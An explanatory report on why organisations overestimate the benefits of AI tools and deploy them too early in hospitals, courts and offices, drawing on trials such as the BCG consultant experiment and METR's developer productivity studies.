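# Overestimated benefits and premature AI deployment in high-stakes settings

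## What are an overestimated benefit and a premature deployment?

Hospitals, courts, law firms and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort patients, draft documents, flag suspected fraud and recommend decisions. Many of the newer systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks from written instructions. Before an organisation uses one of these systems, somebody has to judge whether its benefits will justify its price and the harm it may cause. If that person overestimates the benefits, the organisation may start using the system before anyone has carefully examined what could go wrong.

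The worry is greatest in high-stakes settings, where an error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or legal position. US federal agencies use a similar category, "high-impact" AI. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo to agency heads, applies this label when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing, credit and employment. Having a human make the final decision does not by itself remove a system from the category.

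Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a triage assistant for its emergency department. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, and an LLM suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The vendor reports that the model chose the right urgency level in 95 of 100 written test cases, and the hospital's managers picture fewer deaths in the waiting room. Much else has to go right for accuracy on written test cases to lead to fewer deaths.

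### From an accurate model to a healthier patient

The path from an AI system to a benefit has four links:

1. The model is accurate when tested alone. (It picks the right urgency level on written cases.)
2. The person using it decides better. (The nurse picks the right level more often with it than without it.)
3. The work itself gets better. (Urgent patients reach a doctor sooner.)
4. The people served fare better. (Fewer of them die or deteriorate.)

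This is a shortened version of Fryback and Thornbury's 1991 scheme for medical imaging, which has six levels, from the technical quality of an image to its value for society. Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026) write in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* that success at each level is necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. For AI, the second half of that claim holds up well, but "necessary" is slightly too strong, since a tool that only saves the nurse time could speed up the whole queue without improving any decision.

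A benefit measured on a model alone can disappear as soon as people use the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult one of three LLMs; the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Without human users, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants with access to the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than participants without access.

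The transcripts show two reasons for the lower accuracy. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66 to 73% of conversations, apparently because users left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message held only part of what was needed. Second, even when a model suggested the right condition, many users left it out of their final answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting people to describe their symptoms. But these models could already solve the cases when given the full description, so a higher score on written cases would not by itself have closed the gap.

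A process measure records how people did the work, such as the quality of a clinician's notes. An outcome is what happens to the people served, such as recovery, death or a wrongful debt. AHRQ's *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US agency for health-care quality, notes that most publicly reported measures of care are process measures. This is reasonable, because outcomes depend on many things that no clinician controls. But process can improve without outcomes improving. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) found that Kenyan clinicians with an LLM wrote better notes, but their patients' treatment failed about as often as without it.

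A claim about one link doesn't establish the last one, but buyers often have to treat it as if it did because no other evidence is available. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe, as of March 2023. They found none for 34% of the products. For another 35%, the best evidence concerned technical performance or the software's accuracy by itself. Only 31% had any study of what happened once a radiologist used the product, or of anything after that. Large trials of breast-screening AI have come out since, but at the time of the review, buyers would have been guessing about everything past the first link for roughly seven in ten products.

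### Better than what?

Every link after the first involves a comparison. The nurse decides *better* than she would have without the assistant, and nobody observes what she would have decided. Researchers have two main ways to estimate this.

In a randomized trial, researchers assign access to the AI by chance, so the groups differ systematically only in that access. In an observational study, they compare users with non-users, or the same department before and after adoption, without assigning access, so other differences can affect the results. For example, if the most enthusiastic and best-staffed hospital shift adopts a triage assistant first, its patients may do better for reasons unrelated to the software.

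Randomization protects against that mistake, but a trial can still measure a real effect on a task that barely resembles the job. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of generative AI at work, reports productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments, and generally less in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange. Over 70% of the experiments in the review used simple, well-defined tasks. The studies differ in too many ways to show that a single effect shrinks as conditions get closer to real work, but a manager who applies one of the highest figures to an emergency department is making a large assumption.

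### The deployment rule

Suppose the hospital could put numbers on everything. It should deploy the assistant if

B − C − H > 0

where B is the benefit, C the running cost (licences, training, staff time spent on the tool) and H the expected harm, which is the probability of each kind of harm multiplied by its severity and added up. All of them need the same unit and the same period. The left-hand side is the net benefit.

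B and H are both differences from what would have happened without the AI. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, illustrate this with a clinic that uses AI to read scans for cancer. Of every 1,000 patients, 25 have a cancer that the clinician catches only because of the AI, and these belong in B. Another 10 have a cancer that she misses only because of the AI, and these belong in H. The 30 cancers that she would have missed either way belong in neither.

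In the same example, the AI's net benefit depends on whose benefit is counted. On Lehner and Yeo's scale, the AI more than doubles the value of the clinic's diagnoses, from 0.18 to 0.40. They then account for the blame the clinic receives when a review concludes that the AI caused a missed cancer. They assume that reviewers would uncover 80% of such misses but notice only 1% of the cancers caught thanks to the AI. With blame included, the clinic's own score falls to 0.15, lower than the 0.18 it had without the AI. In what follows, net benefit includes the effects on the people served as well as the organisation's own gains and reputational losses.

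The federal memo comes close to stating the rule, which few organisations write down. Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must document the benefit it expects over its existing process, the costs, and the potential impacts on the public. Someone inside the agency who did not help build the system reviews this assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

An overestimated benefit is an expected gain from deployment that exceeds the gain actually obtained in the same setting, so the hospital's estimate B̂ is greater than B. A benefit measured accurately in one setting can be far too high an estimate for another. An overestimate need not lead to a bad decision. If the assistant delivers half the benefit the managers hoped for and that half still exceeds C + H, they were right to buy it. The error matters when the estimated net benefit is above zero and the real one is below,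 or when a high B̂ makes a large H look tolerable. The largest H that the rule allows is B − C, the break-even harm.

### When is a deployment premature?

A deployment is premature if the organisation deploys before gathering evidence that it could afford and that could have changed the decision. The organisation does not need to remove all doubt, which is impossible, or waste money on tests that would not change the decision.

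Health economists have a way to make "affordable" precise, called value-of-information analysis. As *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains, the most that further evidence could be worth is the expected cost of deciding wrongly on what one knows now. Writing N for the net benefit and E for an average over everything that might be true, that ceiling is

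E[max(N, 0)] − max(E[N], 0)

Say the hospital estimates a 70% chance that the assistant is worth $400,000 and a 30% chance that it does $500,000 of net damage. The average gain is $130,000, so buying looks right. Perfect information would let the hospital avoid the bad case, which is worth 30% of $500,000, or $150,000. A pilot that detected the bad case two-thirds of the time, and never led the hospital to reject a good system, would be worth $100,000. Buying without the pilot is therefore premature if the pilot costs $40,000, including the benefits lost while it runs, but not if it costs $300,000.

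Under this definition, whether a deployment is premature doesn't depend on how it turns out. The hospital that skips the $40,000 pilot has a 70% chance of ending up with a useful assistant, but it will have deployed prematurely even if the assistant is useful. Another hospital might run the pilot and get good results before deploying. Its deployment would not be premature, even if the assistant later failed because a new virus caused symptoms that nobody could have put in a test.

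People find it hard to maintain this distinction. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and told them the odds that the decision-maker had faced. The students rated a surgeon's choice to operate, with an 8% risk of death, at 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, found the same bias. This bias makes it harder to learn from real deployments, because people mostly investigate the ones that went badly.

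Cruise's robotaxis may have failed without having been deployed prematurely. According to Lehner and Yeo, a report in September 2023 credited the cars with 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. About a week later, one of the cars dragged a pedestrian some 20 feet, which a human driver would not have done. California pulled Cruise's licence, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. Lehner and Yeo grant that some may dispute the safety statistics. If the statistics were sound, the accident is weak evidence that Cruise launched too early.

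An organisation that deploys early often cannot gather the missing evidence afterwards. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, a proposal that grew out of an assessment of robotic surgery, calls early adoption a "research killer" because once a technology is in routine use, funding and interest in studying it disappear, and it becomes ethically harder to assign patients to go without it.

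### Where overestimates come from

The vendor's score of 95 out of 100 may be honest and exact but measure the wrong thing for the hospital. In Bean and colleagues' study, models scored above 80% on exam questions about some conditions, but people using the same models identified those conditions less than 20% of the time. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argue in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that many organisations lack staff who can evaluate AI, so they rely on whatever scores are available, which "look rigorous" but give weak guidance about a particular deployment. They also warn that effects can be misattributed. If waiting times fall in the month when the assistant is introduced and two extra nurses start work, the assistant may get the credit.

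**Misjudging one's own gain.** Users may believe that a tool helps them more than it does, and this belief can also reduce the real benefit. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model of a worker who overrates an AI. The worker takes on more projects and puts less effort into each, each project becomes less likely to succeed, and over some range the pair achieves less than the worker would have achieved alone. Experiments are needed to test whether real nurses behave as the model predicts. A different bias could make experts underestimate the benefit. Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overrate their own unaided accuracy, and therefore to see few cases in which the AI would have corrected them.

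**Relying on selected or interested claims.** The people who know most about a product are usually the ones selling it. Only 45% of the newer radiology studies that Antonissen and colleagues found were independent of the vendor. Vendors have little reason to publish disappointing results, so the published average may be too high even if every paper is accurate. Some claims are outright misstatements. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes companies that passed off people's work as AI, and developers who designed tests to support false claims.

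### The causal claim

This report considers the claim that inflated benefit estimates cause organisations to accept risks they have not examined. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) gives an early and strong version of this claim, which is that AI hype "directly" enables the widespread use of unreliable predictive systems in high-stakes decisions.

An inflated estimate of a technology's benefit can plausibly lead even careful decision-makers to deploy it too early. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* summarises an economic model by McCardle in which a decision-maker adopts a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below a lower one, and pays for more information if it is in between. An inflated estimate can move a technology from the middle range to above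 the upper threshold, so that it is adopted without further study. In the triage example, if the vendor's figures persuade the managers that the chance of the bad case is 5% rather than 30%, perfect information seems to be worth only $25,000, and the $40,000 pilot looks like a waste. Given that belief, they sensibly skip the pilot, even though it is the one test that would probably have shown them they were wrong.

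The claim that overestimated benefits cause premature deployment needs more support than a plausible mechanism. The clearest evidence would come from an experiment that gave some managers the vendor's estimate and others a corrected one, then compared how many in each group still ordered the pilot. Records of real deployments can provide some evidence, for instance if managers cited the expected benefit in meeting minutes as their reason for cutting a test short, or halted a deployment once somebody corrected the figure. A high estimate followed by an early launch and a disaster is much weaker evidence, since the same sequence would appear if the managers had been rushing to meet a budget deadline.

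Several findings would count against the claim. Organisations with modest estimates might deploy just as early because a rival or a minister is pressing them. Managers might examine a risk carefully and accept it anyway. Or they might decide first and look for an estimate afterwards, so that the estimate is inflated *because* of the decision and correcting it would not change what they do. Lehner and Yeo's clinic suggests another possibility. If organisations mostly fear blame for the errors that an AI introduces, they will turn down useful systems despite optimistic estimates, and some inflation might bring them closer to the right choice.

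## How much does AI help workers in experiments?

To estimate B in the deployment rule, a hospital or court needs to know how much better people work with an AI than without it. The most trustworthy evidence comes from randomized trials, and most of them found sizeable gains. The best-known trial also found a large loss on a task that seemed to the workers much like the rest of their job.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

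In 2023 the management consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran an experiment on 758 of its consultants, about 7% of those who do its client work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The experiment used GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

About half of the consultants (385 people) had to develop a shoe for a neglected market, from idea to launch, through 18 tasks such as proposing ten ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The other half (373 people) had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. They were then randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short course of videos and documents on writing good prompts. They had reason to try hard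 because BCG would name the top 20% to their supervisors and withhold from the bottom 5% a recognition that counts towards bonuses.

GPT-4 helped consultants a great deal on the shoe project. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Business-school students graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. On average, they gave 4.4 out of 10 to unaided work, 5.7 to work done with GPT-4, and 5.9 to work done with GPT-4 by consultants who had also taken the course. Consultants who scored in the bottom half on the baseline task gained more, but those in the top half gained too.

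The brand question came from the kind of business case BCG uses in job interviews. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when it was simply given the instructions and all the material.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Rated quality of the argument (1–10) |
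| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting course | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Across the two AI groups, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than without AI, and the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from about 16% to 35%. The prompting course did not prevent this. Consultants who took it did worse than those who had GPT-4 without the course, although a gap of that size could be chance (p = 0.08).

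Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. For example, a triage assistant might assess chest pain well but do badly with vague complaints in elderly patients. A nurse who had seen it assess twenty chest pain cases correctly would have little reason to expect it to do worse with those patients.

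### Worse answers, better ratings

The last column of the table matters more than the first for estimating a benefit. Two groups of graders, BCG consultants from outside the experiment and business-school students, scored how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without being told which brand was the right answer. They scored the AI-assisted recommendations 18% to 25% higher.

Wrong recommendations also scored higher when they were written with GPT-4. The paper's estimates imply that a wrong recommendation written with GPT-4 scored about 7, while a correct one written without it scored about 6. The exact gap is uncertain because only about 20 consultants without GPT-4 got the answer wrong, and because some who got it wrong with GPT-4 would have been right without it and may have been better writers to begin with. But consultants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4, so the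 higher scores across all participants are a real effect of using it.

Suppose BCG had run this as an ordinary pilot, with senior partners reading the recommendations to decide whether to buy the tool. They would have seen faster work and better arguments, but unless somebody had worked out the right answer independently, they would have missed the doubling of the error rate. An organisation that judges an AI by reading what its staff produce with it can therefore overestimate B and underestimate H at the same time. In high-stakes settings, organisations often learn the right answer late or never. For example, a welfare office that wrongly refuses a claim may hear nothing more about it.

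This result also casts some doubt on the gains from the shoe project, which were measured only by ratings because shoe ideas have no correct answer. GPT-4 may have just made ordinary ideas sound good. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjusted for spelling and grammar mistakes, the results barely changed. Graders with experience in footwear design also marked all 18 answers again and found slightly larger gains than the business students had. However, when designers scored the individual shoe ideas for creativity alone, the gain was only 12% to 14%, compared with 30% to 34% for overall quality in the main analysis. The improvement was probably more than better wording, though nobody tested the ideas by making or selling the shoes.

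### A task chosen to defeat the model

Dell'Acqua and colleagues openly designed the brand question as a task "at which knowledge workers would excel but AI would struggle", revising it through several rounds of testing until GPT-4 failed. The 19-point drop shows that such tasks existed in 2023, but not how often consultants encounter them. The researchers accept that relying on a single task is a limitation.

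The objection is right, but it applies equally to the gains in speed and quality. The researchers also tested the shoe tasks beforehand to confirm that GPT-4 could produce useful answers, so those gains are averages over tasks selected because the AI did them well. Neither half of the experiment estimates the benefit over a consultant's normal week.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the AI adds a value g to every task inside the frontier. On tasks outside it, suppose that it adds 19 wrong answers per hundred, each costing L, and ignore any time saved. If a share s of the work lies outside, the average gain per task is

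(1 − s)g − 0.19sL

which falls to zero when s = g / (g + 0.19L). If a wrong answer costs ten times what the AI gains on a good task, deployment pays until about a third of the work lies outside the frontier. If a wrong answer costs a thousand times as much, as it might in an emergency department, the limit is about half of one percent. A consulting firm could get by with a rough guess at s. A hospital would need to measure it quite precisely, on its own patients, and the BCG experiment gives it no help with that.

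Two of the findings hold despite the objection. Graders preferred the AI-assisted recommendations even when those recommendations were wrong, which is a problem however rarely the AI fails. The consultants also did not notice that they had crossed the frontier, although the work was familiar, they had an incentive to get it right, and they were free to ignore GPT-4.

### Writing, customer support and office work

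Other experiments used more ordinary tasks, and most of them measured errors less well than the BCG experiment did.

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals writing assignments of 20 to 30 minutes, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. In early 2023 they offered a random half of them ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Those offered ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, 16 minutes instead of 27, and experienced people in the same occupations graded their work 18% higher.

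The participants contributed little to these gains. A third of those offered ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. About half edited it, mostly for less than two minutes, and the editing did not raise their grades. Participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and suggest that it looks more like automation than people learning to work better.

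Pasting ChatGPT's output was a sensible strategy because the assignments did not require precise facts. Noy and Zhang explain that checking facts in open-ended research tasks would have exceeded their budget for evaluators. That is a fair reason, but it means the 40% time saving does not account for fact-checking. A hospital that used ChatGPT for discharge letters would have to check the facts, so it would save less time. Noy and Zhang themselves expect smaller effects in real jobs.

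*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is a longer study of real work. It followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared agents who already had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. The study was not a randomized trial. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

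Other experiments have also found losses among the most skilled workers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found signs that AI disrupted the way the best agents worked. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomized study of about 100 law students who used AI to revise their own memos. The revisions often improved weak memos but sometimes made strong ones worse. This pattern isn't universal, since the better half of the BCG consultants also gained on the shoe project. Still, a hospital whose triage nurses have twenty years' experience should not expect to match an average gain that came mostly from beginners.

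The largest of these experiments covered general office work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft's Copilot, an AI built into the email, document and meeting software they already used. Most of the research team worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. Over six months, workers who used it in more than half the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% reduction. Time in meetings didn't change, and the slight rise in the number of documents people wrote could be due to chance.

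The saving of 3.6 hours is real but easy to misuse. Averaged over everyone who received a licence, including those who rarely opened the tool, the saving was 1.3 hours. A manager who multiplies 3.6 hours by the number of staff with licences will therefore overestimate the benefit almost threefold. The Decoder's *Why AI productivity gets lost between benchmarks and the balance sheet* gives a third figure of about two hours, for active users in the second half of the experiment. Use also varied widely between firms. The average worker with a licence used Copilot in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted use better than their industry or their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents did.

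These savings also don't show what workers did with the spare time. Dillon and colleagues had records of activity but not the content of emails, so they could not tell whether the faster replies were better or worse. The Decoder notes that saved time can be lost to buffers, breaks and extra messages. In an emergency department, spending two fewer hours on email would help patients only if staff spent that time on their care.

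### Checking debt judgments in Los Angeles

One recent legal experiment comes much closer to a high-stakes setting. If a person sued over a debt never responds, a court can rule for the creditor by default, and the debtor may then lose part of their wages. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review up to 30,000 requests for these default judgments a year. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

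In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment. The team then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and quotes the supporting passage from the case file, so that a reviewer can check the recommendation quickly.

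To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students and randomly gave some of them access. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance owed, which requires searching many pages for a figure, but only 5% fewer when comparing the amounts in two documents. Worledge and colleagues suggest that an assistant helps most where a person can verify an answer faster than they could find it. On the BCG brand question, checking GPT-4's recommendation was probably no faster than finding the answer, since the surest way to check it was to redo the analysis.

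This is good evidence for an AI tool in a court, but the accuracy figure combines two kinds of error. The comparison covers about 1,400 decisions on single requirements in each group, and students with the assistant got roughly 75 more right. The counts in the paper imply that only about 8 of those 75 were defects that the unaided students had missed, and that the rest were valid paperwork they had wrongly failed. Both kinds of error matter to a court, but someone facing a wrongful debt judgment benefits only when the reviewer finds the defect.

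In real use, the balance might be better for debtors. The unaided students were suspicious and rejected many cases, whereas the court rejects hardly any. In a random sample of 92 requests, 6 had a major defect of the kind in question, but the court had turned down none for such defects. Court staff also have less than five minutes per case, while students had up to ten, so staff make more errors that an assistant could prevent. But staff with months of practice may need it less. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. Worledge and colleagues present the result as a reason for the court to fund a more realistic trial, which seems right.

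### How far the old numbers still hold

Most of the figures above come from experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not do long pieces of work alone. Today's leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A current model might well answer the BCG brand question correctly from the raw files. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected this, writing that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

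In legal work, the measured benefits of AI have changed quickly. Early experiments found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but did not improve their work much. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomized trial of two later tools: o1-preview, an early model that reasons step by step before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. Both improved the quality of the students' work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. These tools date from 2024 and are now old. Stanford University (2026) describes a more recent study in which contract law instructors wrote 40 questions that a student might ask, answered them, and then rated answers without knowing which came from an AI. The AI systems did about as well as the best human instructor.

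So a manager who quotes the BCG figures today is likely to *underestimate* what a current model can do on a typical consulting task. This weakens any general claim that organisations overestimate AI. Some of the caution that people draw from older experiments is out of date, and so are some of the modest productivity figures. (Trials with software developers have ranged from a large speed-up to a slowdown, partly for this reason.)

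The finding about ratings should remain true for longer. It depends on readers being unable to tell a sound argument from a fluent one when they haven't been given the answer, and a better model does not improve their ability to do so. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors will probably be harder to spot because the obvious ones are eliminated first.

### What remains uneven

Average performance can improve a great deal while the worst answers stay very bad. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) examined this by giving ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same job 20 times. OpenAI has since replaced that model. The job came from a 2016 competition in which entrants, without seeing the data, had to write a single program to estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 datasets. The organisers had simulated the results, so they knew the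 true effects. The model received the same instructions as the nine teams of PhD-level statisticians who had entered.

Three of the model's 20 programs did not run. Another five produced nonsense, including two with a typical error of more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect. Four more ran but did clearly worse than the experts. The remaining eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranked experts, and all eight relied on an existing software package for the hard statistics. Most of the failures occurred when the model tried to program a method from scratch.

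Anyone who tried the model once would have had a 40% chance of getting respectable work, which might have convinced them that it could do the job, and the same chance of getting a program that crashed or produced nonsense. A benchmark score that gives the percentage correct from one attempt per question would hide this difference, because slightly wrong and absurd answers both count as failures, even though they add very different amounts to H.

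This experiment supports only limited conclusions because it covers one task and one superseded model. An AI agent that can run its own code would usually discover that a program crashes. An answer that is off by 100 billion standard deviations is also one of the safest kinds of error, since anyone who looked at it would reject it. The comparison with humans is slightly unfair to the model, because each team chose to enter and submitted its best attempt, while all of the model's attempts counted.

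Even the eight good programs gave uncertainty ranges that missed the true effect more often than most of the experts' ranges did. A health agency using such a program to judge a new drug would get a plausible estimate with a misleading margin of error, and nothing in the output would show the error.

Models can also differ in how they respond to questions they can't answer reliably. If a factual test lets a model decline to answer, the tester can count how often it guesses instead.

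A buyer who compares only the number of correct answers will miss this difference. Two models might each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on 60% of the 20 it cannot answer, so it gives 12 wrong answers and leaves 8 questions unanswered. The second guesses on only 5% of them, so it gives one wrong answer and leaves 19 unanswered. The second model is more annoying to work with and may well look weaker in a quick demonstration. But in an emergency department, it would show the nurse which 19 patients to assess herself, while the first would give her 12 wrong urgency levels that looked just like the 80 right ones.

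## Why do users think AI helps more than it does?

The easiest way to estimate the benefit of an AI tool is to ask the people who use it. A hospital that has given its triage nurses an AI assistant for a month can send them a questionnaire, and if most say it saves them time, the managers have a figure for B. But that figure is only as accurate as the nurses' sense of how much the tool helps. The BCG consultants, for example, did not notice when GPT-4 was leading them to the wrong brand. The best evidence on whether people can judge their own gain comes from software development.

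### The developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran with 16 programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The trial is relevant here even though programming is often not high-stakes in the sense used in this report, because as of spring 2026, METR knew of no other study that had both asked people how much AI sped them up and measured its effect on their speed.

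Each developer first listed real jobs the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers finished 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and recorded how long they spent on each.

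For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result work out like this:

| Whose figure | Time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 62 minutes |
| The developers, before each job | 76 minutes |
| The developers, after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

AI made the developers 19% slower, but after many hours of using it they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

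With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and METR (2026) gives an interval from 2% to 39%. The evidence that the developers overestimated AI's help is stronger. Even if AI had slowed them by only 2%, the job in the table would have taken 102 minutes, which is 22 minutes longer than they believed.

The developers were fairly good at forecasting which jobs would be long and which short. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI, and METR calculated the slowdown from times that the developers themselves had reported. But they had no comparison for each job. A developer who has just spent two hours fixing a bug with AI cannot know that it would have taken an hour and forty minutes without AI, because they fix each bug only once.

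In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them, and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. Four concern the setting and the tools: the developers knew their code very well, the projects were huge, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The fifth is over-optimism about AI, because people who think it is helping will keep using it on tasks where it isn't. The trial was too small to test these causes separately, so they are tentative.

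The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, used by experts on code they knew well, so it is not an estimate of AI's effect on programming today. The developers' mistake about their own speed is a separate finding. Newer models don't automatically make it obsolete, because they don't show people how long the job would have taken without them. The mistake could still disappear if the tools improve until they do save 20%, since anyone who already believed in a 20% saving would then be right, even if they were no better at judging their own speed.

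### When nobody wants to work without AI

Something like that may have happened within months. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The 18% is close to the saving that the original group had wrongly believed they were getting. Both intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% saving to a 9% loss for the returning developers and from a 15% saving to a 9% loss for the new ones.

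METR thinks these figures are probably too low. By late 2025 many programmers relied on AI agents that carry out whole tasks, and more of them refused to join a trial that would make them do half their work without AI. Those who refused were probably the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

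Leaving out even one such job can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has eight jobs that each take two hours by hand, on which AI saves 10%, and one job that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all nine jobs, AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54%. If the developer keeps the big job out of the trial, the researchers see a saving of 10%.

Other problems also made the data less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

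So the true saving was probably larger than METR measured, but nobody knows by how much. The only evidence on the missing jobs is developers' beliefs about how much time AI would have saved, and the first trial is a good reason to distrust such beliefs. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on jobs where the developer had predicted a large gain. This supports METR's account, since AI helped more on the jobs where developers expected it to. But the difference is modest, and no reanalysis can recover jobs that developers never submitted.

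The first trial probably had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant recalls holding back jobs that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. If others did the same, AI may have helped with the developers' work overall more than the trial suggests. That would not explain the errors in their forecasts, because they made a separate forecast for each job that METR then timed.

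If a hospital gives an AI triage assistant to every nurse and tests it a year later, the nurses who like it best will refuse to join the control group, and others may ask to keep it for the most complicated patients. The trial will then understate the benefit, while a questionnaire given to the same nurses may well overstate it. The hospital would do better to assign access at random at the start, before anyone depends on the tool.

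METR has since piloted a way around the problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave every participant eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Nobody had to go without AI, but the researchers randomly gave some people Fable 5 and others the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a gain over an older model rather than over no AI, so a hospital could use this design to decide whether to upgrade its AI assistant but not whether to have one.

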